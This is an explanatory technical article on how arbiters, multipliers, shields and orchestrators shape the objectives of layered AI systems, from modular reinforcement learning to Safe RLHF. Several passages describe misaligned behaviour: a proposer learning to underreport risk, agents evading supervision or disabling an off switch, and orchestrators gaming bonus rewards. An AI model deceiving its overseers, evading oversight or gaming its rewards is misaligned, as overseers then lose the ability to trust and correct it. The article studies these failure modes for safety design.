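# The arbiter's objective in layered AI safety architectures

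## What an arbiter is, and what it means for its objective to govern

In many AI systems, some parts, called proposers, each suggest an action or an answer, and another part, the arbiter, determines which suggestion the system carries out. This design is called a layered architecture. Robot builders were using it by the 1990s. In the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, a control system for robot vehicles, separate programs for jobs such as following the road and avoiding obstacles sent votes to a central arbiter, which combined them into one command. Chatbots now use much the same arrangement, in which one language model writes an answer and a second may check it before the user sees it.

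Developers like this arrangement partly for safety. A smaller component that filters a large learned component's outputs by a clear rule looks easier to check than the large component itself, and if it makes the final decision, it may be the only part that needs checking. How far this reasoning holds depends on whether the arbiter's objective becomes the objective of the whole system, and on whether optimizing the arbiter, or a model that learns from its verdicts, weakens the constraints the arbiter is meant to enforce.

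### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and seeing what happens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the learner to a child on a bicycle, who tries things, falls off and adjusts without being given a mathematical model of balance and friction. At each step the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number and arrives in a new state.

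That number is the reward, and it defines the agent's goal, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says of robots. The agent is meant to collect as much reward as possible over time, so a step that earns little can still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later. In symbols, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

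A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. It can be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance, so we write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

In a layered system, the action executed can differ from the one the agent's policy picks, whereas in the textbook picture they are always the same. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this with a function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They distinguish the "virtual" policy, which the agent has learned, from the "empirical" policy, which the system carries out. Suppose an agent's virtual policy is to turn left 50% of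 the time, go straight 30% of the time and turn right 20% of the time. If an arbiter forbids left turns and rescales the remaining probabilities, the empirical policy is 60% straight and 40% right, while the virtual policy is unchanged.

### Five kinds of arbiter

In modular reinforcement learning, several learners, called modules, each pursue a subgoal, and an arbiter selects the module whose preferred action the agent will take. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) presents one such arbiter.

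Other arbiters weigh reward against a constraint. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often record harm as a separate number, the cost, and set a limit on it. *ProSh* (2025) uses the standard formulation, which is to maximize expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. A common approach turns the limit into a penalty, so that the agent maximizes reward minus a multiplier times cost. Such a system may have no separate arbiter program. The multiplier serves as the arbiter because it sets the rate at which the system trades harm for reward.

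An arbiter can also block or replace actions, as a shield does when it stands between the agent and the world and stops actions it classes as unsafe. *RECREG* (2026) divides the field between the previous approach, which puts safety into the learning objective, and external mechanisms that directly modify the agent's actions. A penalty works through what the agent learns, and *ProSh* faults traditional penalty methods for giving no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the finished policy. A shield acts on every action regardless of what the agent has learned, and the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as a way to get provable safety while the system runs. Guard models similarly allow or block a language model's requests and answers, though a learned classifier provides no such proof.

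A router decides which model will answer a request. It usually acts before any model has proposed an answer, so it selects a proposer and accepts whatever answer that model gives. Its objective tends to concern price and quality, so easy questions go to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The choice can also affect safety, because two models may treat the same dangerous request differently.

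Finally, some arbiters judge by written rules. A judge model is a language model that reads an answer alongside a constitution, a document of principles, and decides whether the answer complies. Its objective is the constitution as the model interprets it.

These categories overlap. *ProSh* combines a shield with a cost limit, and a commercial chatbot can have a router before its main model and a guard model after it.

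### Why watching the system is not enough

We cannot identify the objective that governs such a system from its behaviour alone, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour and found a large set of reward functions that fit equally well.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) constructs a reward for any policy by assigning 1 to doing what the policy does and 0 to doing anything else. An agent that maximizes this reward behaves exactly like the policy. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives an example from the researcher Rohin Shah, in which a creature that only twitches on the ground is maximizing a function that returns 1 whenever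 it twitches the way it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such silly reward functions. They describe an agent as a pair, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns rewards into behaviour, well or badly. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if only by ignoring the reward and outputting the policy. A policy that maximizes one reward function also fits a planner that minimizes the opposite reward. Once the policy has been described, these silly pairs take almost no further description, whereas a realistic account of a person's aims and biases takes much more.

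More observation helps in some cases. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers agents whose planning method is known. Even for these agents, a family of rewards produces the same policy in a given environment, however much data one collects. For example, adding a reward for entering a state and subtracting a matching amount for leaving it doesn't change the agent's best policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that this ambiguity goes away if one can observe behavior under the same reward in different conditions, such as sufficiently different environments. But that result assumes an agent that plans well by a known standard. For an agent of unknown rationality, Armstrong and Mindermann find that no number of environments is enough.

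A layered system is in one respect easier to analyze than a human being, because its developers usually know what objective they wrote into each component. But they can't tell by observation which of those objectives governs the system's behavior. A delivery robot that always takes the quick road might have an arbiter that optimizes for speed, one that optimizes for safety but underestimates the danger, or one that approves whichever proposal arrives first. Because the components are software, however, the developers can change one of them and see what happens.

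### The counterfactual test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this kind of intervention into a formal method. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximize profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. In their worked example, a mouse lives on a strip of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn of the change, its decision rule flips. They vary one mechanism, hold all the others fixed and see whether the decision rule responds, which they call a "test for goal-directed influence".

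The same procedure works on the components of a layered system. Let $B(o_A, o_1, \dots, o_n)$ be the behaviour that the system executes when the arbiter has objective $o_A$ and the proposers have objectives $o_1$ to $o_n$. If replacing $o_A$ while keeping the other objectives fixed changes $B$, the arbiter's objective affects what the system does. The same test applies to each proposer's objective. The effective objective is the one that the executed behaviour follows as each objective changes in turn.

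In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot has two route planners. One proposes a 10-minute route with a 2% risk of collision, and the other a 15-minute route with a 0.1% risk. The arbiter scores each route as −minutes − (weight × risk), and the robot takes the route with the higher score.

| Route | Minutes | Collision risk | Score at weight 100 | Score at weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2% | −12 | −30 |
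| Slow | 15 | 0.1% | −15.1 | −16 |

With a weight of 100, a collision that is certain to happen counts as much as 100 minutes of delay, and the robot takes the fast route. With a weight of 1,000, it takes the slow route. The proposers run the same code and offer the same two routes in both cases, so the arbiter's objective passes the test in this system.

The example also shows how the test can be misread. The scores cross at a weight of about 263 (5 minutes divided by a difference in risk of 0.019). An engineer who raised the weight from 100 to 200 would see no change in the arbiter's choice and might wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter. A single null result is weak evidence, so the test needs to cover a range of changes and situations.

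The other mistake is to test only the arbiter. Suppose the engineer gives the cautious planner a new objective, and it now proposes a compromise route that takes 12 minutes at 0.5% risk. At weight 100 the compromise scores −12.5, and the robot still takes the fast route. At weight 1,000 the compromise scores −17, which beats the fast route's −30, so the robot takes the compromise. The robot's behaviour has changed even though the arbiter is the same. The old slow route would have scored higher, at −16, but no planner proposes it any more. An arbiter can choose only among the options it receives, and those options depend on the proposers' objectives.

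In some systems, the component that makes the final decision has hardly any goal of its own. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor-critic, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor uses those predictions to pick one. The actor's objective is to follow the critic's scores, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. Neither objective is to obtain reward, but together the two components steer towards it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a plausible-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent would lead an analyst to conclude, wrongly, that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Inferring the system's objective from that of the deciding component would be misleading in much the same way.

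### Two pressures on an arbiter

The effect of changing an arbiter's objective may depend on whether the proposers can adapt to the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents settle on their policies, to which the agents can adapt, from interventions made afterwards, to which they cannot. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, though its designers would have built a different one had they known. Most trained policies are similarly frozen, and only the training process would have produced something different. The robot passed its test with frozen planners. If they were retrained under the new arbiter, they may propose different routes, so the test result may differ too.

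This matters because developers rarely leave a system alone, and their optimization can land in two different places.

Tuning the arbiter means changing its own weights, threshold or instructions. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 1,000 and customers complain about late parcels. The engineers lower the weight a little each month and watch delivery times. Nothing changes for a long while, until the weight falls below 263. The robot then switches to the fast route, and its risk of collision rises to 20 times what it was. No one decided to accept that risk. The engineers were trying to improve punctuality, but the weight they lowered had also kept the robot on the safer route.

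Training a proposer on the arbiter's verdicts changes the proposer but not the arbiter. Suppose the fast planner earns a reward each time the arbiter selects its route. It might learn to find safer routes, as intended. But if the arbiter relies on each planner's estimate of risk, the fast planner could instead learn to report 0.1% for a route whose true risk is 2%. At a risk weight of 1,000, that route scores −11 and the slow one scores −16, so the robot takes the fast planner's route.

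Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms of this adaptation. With what they call an adversarial policy incentive, an agent may prefer actions that don't trigger the constraint, or have a policy that only appears acceptable to an overseer. With what they call an adversarial state incentive, it may steer towards situations where the constraint is less effective, for example by hiding from supervision or disabling an off switch in advance. Neither requires changing the arbiter. Even if the robot's engineers permanently fixed the weight at 1,000, the planner with the false risk estimate would still have its route accepted.

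## Arbiters that choose between modules

The delivery robot's arbiter scored each route with a formula that its engineers had written. In modular reinforcement learning, each module learns its own scores, and the arbiter has to choose one action based on several sets of scores.

The usual example is a grid world with a bunny, some food and a wolf. When the bunny eats the food, more appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches the bunny, the bunny starts again in a new place. On a 5×5 grid, each of the three can be in 25 places, so a single learner would have to handle 25³ = 15,625 situations. Simpkins and Isbell split the problem between two modules. FindFood tracks only the bunny and the food, AvoidWolf tracks only the bunny and the wolf, and each handles 625 situations. Both modules learn after every move, when each observes the bunny's action and receives its own reward.

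### Adding up the modules' values

The simplest arbiter adds. Each module $i$ learns an action value $Q_i(s,a)$, which is the total future reward it predicts, on its own reward scale, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The arbiter then picks the action with the highest sum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that this method leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole if the modules learn with the Sarsa algorithm. A Sarsa module learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next. The better-known Q-learning algorithm assumes that the module's own preferred action will come next, and Russell and Zimdars found that this makes the agent worse overall. For example, a Q-learning AvoidWolf module would rate a square next to the wolf as fairly safe because its own next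 move would be to step away, even though the arbiter might send the bunny after food instead.

"Best" here means best by the sum of the modules' rewards. An additive arbiter has no objective of its own, so the system's effective objective comes from the modules, and changing any module's reward can change what the bunny does.

Even a change of units can do this. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives an example in which the wolf stands between the bunny and the food. FindFood gives a value of 0.8 to moving right, towards the food, and 0.62 to moving left (correcting a small arithmetic slip in the original). AvoidWolf gives −0.4 to moving right and 0.95 to moving left. The sums are 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the bunny moves left, away from the wolf. If a programmer multiplies FindFood's rewards by ten, its values become 8.0 and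 6.2, the sums become 7.6 and 7.15, and the bunny moves right, into the wolf. FindFood still ranks the two moves in the same order, and AvoidWolf hasn't changed.

Earlier modular systems mostly avoided this problem because, as Simpkins and Isbell point out, a single team wrote all the modules with comparable rewards. Modules from different programmers would need a common scale, which may not exist. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same difficulty for agents that divide their confidence among several moral theories. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", adding the two gives the second far too much weight, and it is unclear what common scale could fit theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology.

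A common scale isn't enough either if the modules discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. When the agent adds the two values, working forever is worth 3.00, playing forever is worth 1.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20. So it plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans by its own calculation.

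Pitis proves that, under a few seemingly mild axioms, no ordinary reward function can combine objectives with arbitrary discount rates. Combining them requires a reward that depends on history, for example one that tracks how much the agent has already played. A system that pairs a long-sighted safety module with a short-sighted task module could have the same problem and put off a precaution, such as maintenance, indefinitely. Its behaviour would then not even follow the sum of its modules' objectives.

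### Why a neutral arbiter is impossible

One might hope for a fairer rule than addition. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that no rule can have all the properties a designer would want. Simpkins and Isbell list five:

- Universality: the arbiter can handle any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers action A, the arbiter selects A.
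- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the arbiter's choice between A and B depends only on how the modules compare A and B, whatever they think of a third action C.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's values by a positive constant doesn't change the arbiter's choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single module always gets its way.

The proof treats the agent as a society in which the modules are voters and the actions are candidates. It then applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a similar list of conditions. (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the familiar version with unanimity comes from the second edition of Arrow's book, and that the original paper of 1950 used two other conditions in its place.)

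The theorem about rankings applies to modules even though they supply numbers, which contain more information than rankings. Scale invariance stops the arbiter from comparing the strength of one module's preference with another's. Independence of irrelevant alternatives stops it from measuring strength within a module, for instance by noticing that A lies halfway between B and C, because it may not consult C when it compares A with B. If the zero point of each scale is also arbitrary, the arbiter can use only the information in a ranked ballot, which is which action each module prefers in each pair.

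Majority voting can fail to pick a winner when there are three actions. For example, a robot's speed module might rank its moves left, straight, right, while its safety module ranks them straight, right, left, and its battery module ranks them right, left, straight. Left beats straight by two votes to one, straight beats right by two to one, and right beats left by two to one, so no move beats both of the others. This can't happen with only two actions, but it can with the bunny's four.

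A designer therefore has to give something up. Designers who use additive arbitration give up scale invariance. Bhat and colleagues gave up non-dictatorship and argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that chooses among the others. This settles by design whose objective governs. Since an arbiter cannot count votes neutrally under these conditions, someone has to give it an objective, and that objective will prevail wherever the modules disagree.

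### Arbi-Q

Bhat and colleagues left open how the dictator should choose. Simpkins and Isbell filled the gap with an algorithm called Arbi-Q, in which the arbiter is itself a reinforcement learner. Its "actions" are the modules. Each step goes as follows:

1. The arbiter observes the state and picks a module. It usually takes the one with the highest value in its own table, but while it is learning it sometimes tries another.
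2. The chosen module picks an action according to its own values, and the bunny carries it out.
3. The arbiter receives a reward from its own reward function and updates its estimate of how good it is to pick that module in that state.
4. Every module, whether or not the arbiter chose it, updates its values using its own reward.

The arbiter learns to hand control to AvoidWolf when the wolf is close and to FindFood when it is far away. It does not use the modules' values, so their scale cannot affect its choice. A programmer writes the arbiter's reward separately, and it need not be related to the modules' rewards. Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent should do each job. A bunny finds food and avoids wolves in order to live longer, so they call the arbiter's goal LiveLongProsper.

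Arbi-Q's modules gain nothing when the arbiter picks them, so they lack the incentive that could lead the delivery robot's planner to underreport its risk.

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with an additive arbiter. They paused learning at regular intervals and measured the average score per step, with 1 point for finding food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. Then they multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, as if someone had swapped in another programmer's module. The additive agent settled at a lower score than before, while Arbi-Q's performance did not drop.

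The comparison favours Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbiter was trained to maximise the same score that the experiment uses to measure success. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that the wolf caught the bunny more often. The additive bunny is likely to be more cautious when AvoidWolf's rewards are ten times larger, and a bunny that always stays safe but never eats scores only 0.5 per step, so some of what the experiment counts as degradation may be extra safety.

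### How much risk the bunny accepts

We can use the published rewards to work out how each arbiter trades food against danger in a single step. The "sum" columns show what an additive arbiter adds up.

| Outcome | Arbi-Q's arbiter | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny finds food | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Safe step, no food | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
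| Wolf catches bunny | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | −10.1 |

Suppose FindFood proposes a move that leads to the wolf with probability $p$ and to food otherwise, while AvoidWolf proposes a safe move that finds no food. We ignore what happens afterwards.

Arbi-Q's arbiter values the risky move at $1-p$ and the safe move at 0.5, so it accepts a risk of up to 50%. The additive arbiter values them at $1.1(1-p) - 1.1p$ and 0, so its limit is also 50%. After the scaling, the additive arbiter values them at $2(1-p) - 10.1p$ and 0.9, and its limit falls to 1.1/12.1, or about 9%. In general, if a programmer multiplies AvoidWolf's rewards by $k$, the additive arbiter's limit becomes $1/(1+k)$, while Arbi-Q's stays at 50%.

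Whether it is good that Arbi-Q ignores the scale of the rewards depends on why someone multiplied them by ten. If the factor was an accident of units, Arbi-Q keeps it from changing the bunny's behaviour. But if a safety engineer had discovered that the wolf was ten times as harmful as everyone thought, Arbi-Q would discard that information. AvoidWolf can still propose a way to escape, but like any safety module under a scale-invariant arbiter, it can't signal how bad it would be to stay.

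The programmer then has to encode severity in the arbiter's own reward. Lowering Arbi-Q's limit to 9%, for example, would mean changing the reward for meeting the wolf from 0 to −4.5. Whoever tunes the arbiter therefore also controls the constraint. If the programmer instead doubles the arbiter's reward for food, the limit rises to 75%, even though AvoidWolf is unchanged.

Additive arbitration isn't a safe alternative, since it gives every other module the same power as the safety module. For example, multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten raises the limit from 50% to 91%. A designer could avoid trading safety against other rewards by giving safety strict priority, but neither arbiter does this.

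### A tipping point in Pac-Man

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment close to the counterfactual test in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. They changed the arbiter's objective while keeping its two modules fixed.

The experiment used the video game Pac-Man, with a rule against eating ghosts, which normally earns points. One policy played for points and averaged 1,676 a game. The other learned the rule from 100 demonstrations by a simulated player that avoided eating ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time. This constraint policy averaged 1,269 points and ate an average of 0.03 ghosts a game. An arbiter, which the researchers called an orchestrator, chose between the two policies at each moment. They trained it on $\lambda$ times the constraint reward plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the game reward, including estimates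 of later rewards.

The agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. Neither policy had changed, so the difference came from the arbiter's objective.

At moderate values of $\lambda$, the arbiter combined the two policies by playing for points until Pac-Man swallowed a capsule that made the ghosts edible, then switching to the constraint policy until the capsule wore off. But the sharp threshold carries the same danger as the delivery robot's risk weight. Engineers who lowered $\lambda$ gradually from 0.4 would get little warning before a change of less than 0.01 removed almost all of the constraint's effect.

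### Managers, options and subagents

Arbi-Q's arbiter chooses a module at every step, while the upper level in hierarchical reinforcement learning hands over control for longer. Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh developed the best-known version, the options framework, in the late 1990s. An option is an action that takes several steps, such as "go to the door". It consists of a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. The upper-level policy chooses among options and learns from the reward the agent collects while each one runs.

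The upper level thus receives the final reward. If the designers train an option on its own subgoal, it can achieve that subgoal in ways that reduce the final reward. An option rewarded for getting a robot to the door as fast as possible may learn to cut across a freshly mopped floor, because only the upper level loses reward when somebody complains.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton made this separation a principle in 1993, in a design called feudal reinforcement learning. A manager sets tasks for its sub-managers and rewards them if and only if they complete those tasks, regardless of whether the outcome helps the manager achieve its own goal. This lets the lower levels learn useful skills while the manager is still learning what to ask for, but it also pushes them to carry out bad orders as faithfully as good ones.

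Some language-model agents now have a similar structure. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes systems in which one model, the orchestrator, plans a task, creates subagents as it goes along and combines their results. The orchestrator is a manager because it sets the subgoals, and an arbiter because it decides what goes into the final answer. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator gives each subagent a subgoal, selected context, a set of tools and a budget. An evaluator assigns the final reward only after the whole task ends, when several subagents may each have taken dozens of steps.

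Developers can train the orchestrator alone. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), training rewards the orchestrator for good results, low cost and workable plans, while the models that do the work stay frozen and keep whatever objectives their earlier training gave them.

Because the final reward comes so late, developers often add smaller rewards for useful behavior, which an orchestrator can earn without doing the task well. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds together rewards for a correct answer, following the output format, using varied tools in parallel, and efficiency. A run that calls many different tools at once but gets the answer wrong can still earn part of the total.

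Moonshot AI used a similar mixture to train the orchestrator of its model Kimi K2.5, which could create up to 100 subagents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the reward combined task performance with bonuses for running subagents in parallel and for having them finish their work. An orchestrator could collect both bonuses by splitting the work into many trivial pieces. Moonshot gradually reduced the bonuses during training and used a metric that distinguishes real parallel progress from unnecessary subtasks.

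None of these training rewards has a separate term for harm. Neither does the objective in *AOrchestra* (2026), which is to maximize task success, optionally minus a penalty for cost. If one subagent refuses a dangerous subtask and another completes it, training will favour an orchestrator that chooses the second, unless the task evaluator penalizes the harm. Much as with AvoidWolf under Arbi-Q, the first subagent's safety training then affects what that subagent offers, but the arbiter's reward doesn't account for how serious the danger was.

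### What the arbiter cannot reach

Like the delivery robot's arbiter, Arbi-Q can choose only among the proposals it receives. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this limitation, since the best action may not be any module's first choice. If FindFood proposes moving right and AvoidWolf proposes moving left, Arbi-Q cannot choose to move up, even if that would bring the bunny closer to the food and keep it out of the wolf's reach. Unanimity, one of the desirable properties listed earlier, makes this worse. When both modules prefer the same bad move, the arbiter has to accept it, even if another move would earn the arbiter more reward.

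Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this limit matters in practice. They tested Arbi-Q on a version of the bunny world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. Reward scales did not affect it, as claimed, but it learned slowly and settled on inferior policies. They also noticed that the original paper had plotted Arbi-Q and the additive arbiter on different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q was orders of magnitude slower.

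Their explanation is that Arbi-Q gives one module complete control. In their bunny world, the predator is almost always following the bunny. The food module doesn't account for the predator, so giving it control may get the bunny killed, but the bunny doesn't collect food if the predator module keeps control. The predator module assigns equal value to all moves that avoid immediate death, so a sensible compromise would be to pick whichever of those moves brings the bunny closest to food.

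*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls choosing a single module "hard selection" and mixing several by weight "soft selection". Gupta and colleagues' arbiter, GRACIAS, uses soft selection. In each state, it gives every module a weight between 0 and 1, adds up the weighted action values and takes the action with the highest total. It learns the weights from a reward for the agent as a whole, so it can correct for a module with inflated rewards and still find compromises between modules. In their tests, it handled mismatched reward scales and learned better policies than Arbi-Q.

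GRACIAS still depends on what its modules have learned. If every module values action A above action B, no set of positive weights will make the arbiter choose B. So even an arbiter with a good safety objective cannot protect the bunny from a danger that none of its modules accounts for.

Language-model orchestrators have more freedom. Those in *SwarmBench* can create a subagent with a different role, model or set of tools when no existing one is suitable, and the one in *AOrchestra* also creates subagents as it runs. A product router that chooses among a fixed set of models cannot add one, so if every model in the set would give a dangerous answer to a request, the system will too.

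## Arbiters that weigh reward against a constraint

The Pac-Man arbiter balanced points against ghosts with a weight that the researchers chose by hand. In another approach, from safe reinforcement learning, the designer decides how much harm is acceptable, and the training algorithm finds the weight that keeps harm within that limit.

### The limit and its price

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the usual reinforcement learning setting of states, actions and rewards, and the constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, $d$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the problem is

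$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The objective rules out any policy that breaks the limit, however much reward it earns, and gives no extra value to further safety once a policy is within the limit.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number, so they can't use the limit directly. The usual solution is the Lagrangian, which subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit:

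$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The problem then becomes an ordinary learning problem in which the reward at each step is $r - \lambda c$, the original reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to increase $L$, and it changes the multiplier $\lambda$ to decrease $L$, with a step size $\eta$:

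$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

This second step acts as an automatic arbiter by raising the multiplier, the weight on the constraint, while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under, though never below zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplier as a kind of memory because it adds up how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements so far.

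Suppose an agent has two possible behaviours. Behaviour A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, behaviour B earns 4 at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 1. Always choosing A would break the limit, but the agent can earn more than 4 on average by choosing A some of the time. If it chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $4p$. The limit allows $p$ to be at most a quarter, so the highest expected reward is 5.5.

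The multiplier can find this mix without anyone working it out. A is worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and B is worth 4, so the agent prefers A when $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and B when it is above. With a step size of 0.2 and a multiplier that starts at zero, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Choice | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | 4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | A | 4 | +0.6 |
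| 4 | 1.8 | B | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | B | 0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | A | 4 | +0.6 |
| 7 | 2.0 | B | 0 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | B | 0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 1.6 | B | 0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | A | 4 | +0.6 |

From round 6 on, the agent repeats one round of A and three of B. Its average cost is exactly 1 and its average reward is 5.5, although it never settles on a single behaviour.

The balance point of 1.5 is also what economists call a shadow price, the reward the designer could gain by relaxing the limit by one unit. If the designer raises $d$ from 1 to 2, the agent can choose A half the time and earn 7, a gain of 1.5.

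### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this method to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When people give only one overall preference, each person has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

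Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which is meant to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

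The researchers wanted no answer to any prompt to have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter or looser. They alternated between updating the language model and updating the multiplier.

After three rounds of training, the small chat model Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers to the researchers' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The multiplier may account for only part of this improvement, because the researchers also attacked the model between rounds and added successful attacks to the training prompts. Their comparison of the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of its effect. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of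 the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. With a fixed weight, the results depended heavily on its value, and at the extremes the model wrote gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, the final model's win rates for helpfulness and safety were around 70% whatever the multiplier's starting value. During training, the multiplier rose quickly to its maximum, stayed there, then oscillated, and finally fell to zero once the model had learned to stay under the limit.

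That maximum was added because unrestricted updates could make the model collapse, but it also limits the penalty for harm. In the example with A and B, a cap of 1.4 would leave the multiplier stuck at its maximum and the agent choosing A every time, causing four times the permitted harm.

The multiplier in these systems works only during training. It shapes the language model but does not check the answers that users later receive.

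### Safety compensation

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the cost model scores the answers −3 and +2. The average is −0.5, which is below a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". An answer that is safer than necessary can offset a harmful answer to another prompt. A model can therefore meet the limit while being too restrictive on some prompts and dangerous on others.

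Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model whose average cost was already under the limit, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer. This is expected, because the update rule raises the multiplier only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

The same problem can occur when the average cost meets the limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, compared two values of $\lambda$ under a cost limit of 0. They judged 0.4 better than 1 because it gave a higher average reward (4.26 against 2.90) and its average cost of −0.58 met the limit. But they reported a spread of ±16.70 around that average cost. If the costs were normally distributed with that spread, nearly half of the answers would exceed the limit, compared with less than a quarter at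 $\lambda = 1$.

To fix this, Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so −3 becomes 0, +2 stays 2, and the average is 1. This average can reach zero only if every answer is within the limit. The penalty weight grows whenever the model produces unsafe answers and never decreases, though it too has a cap.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other:

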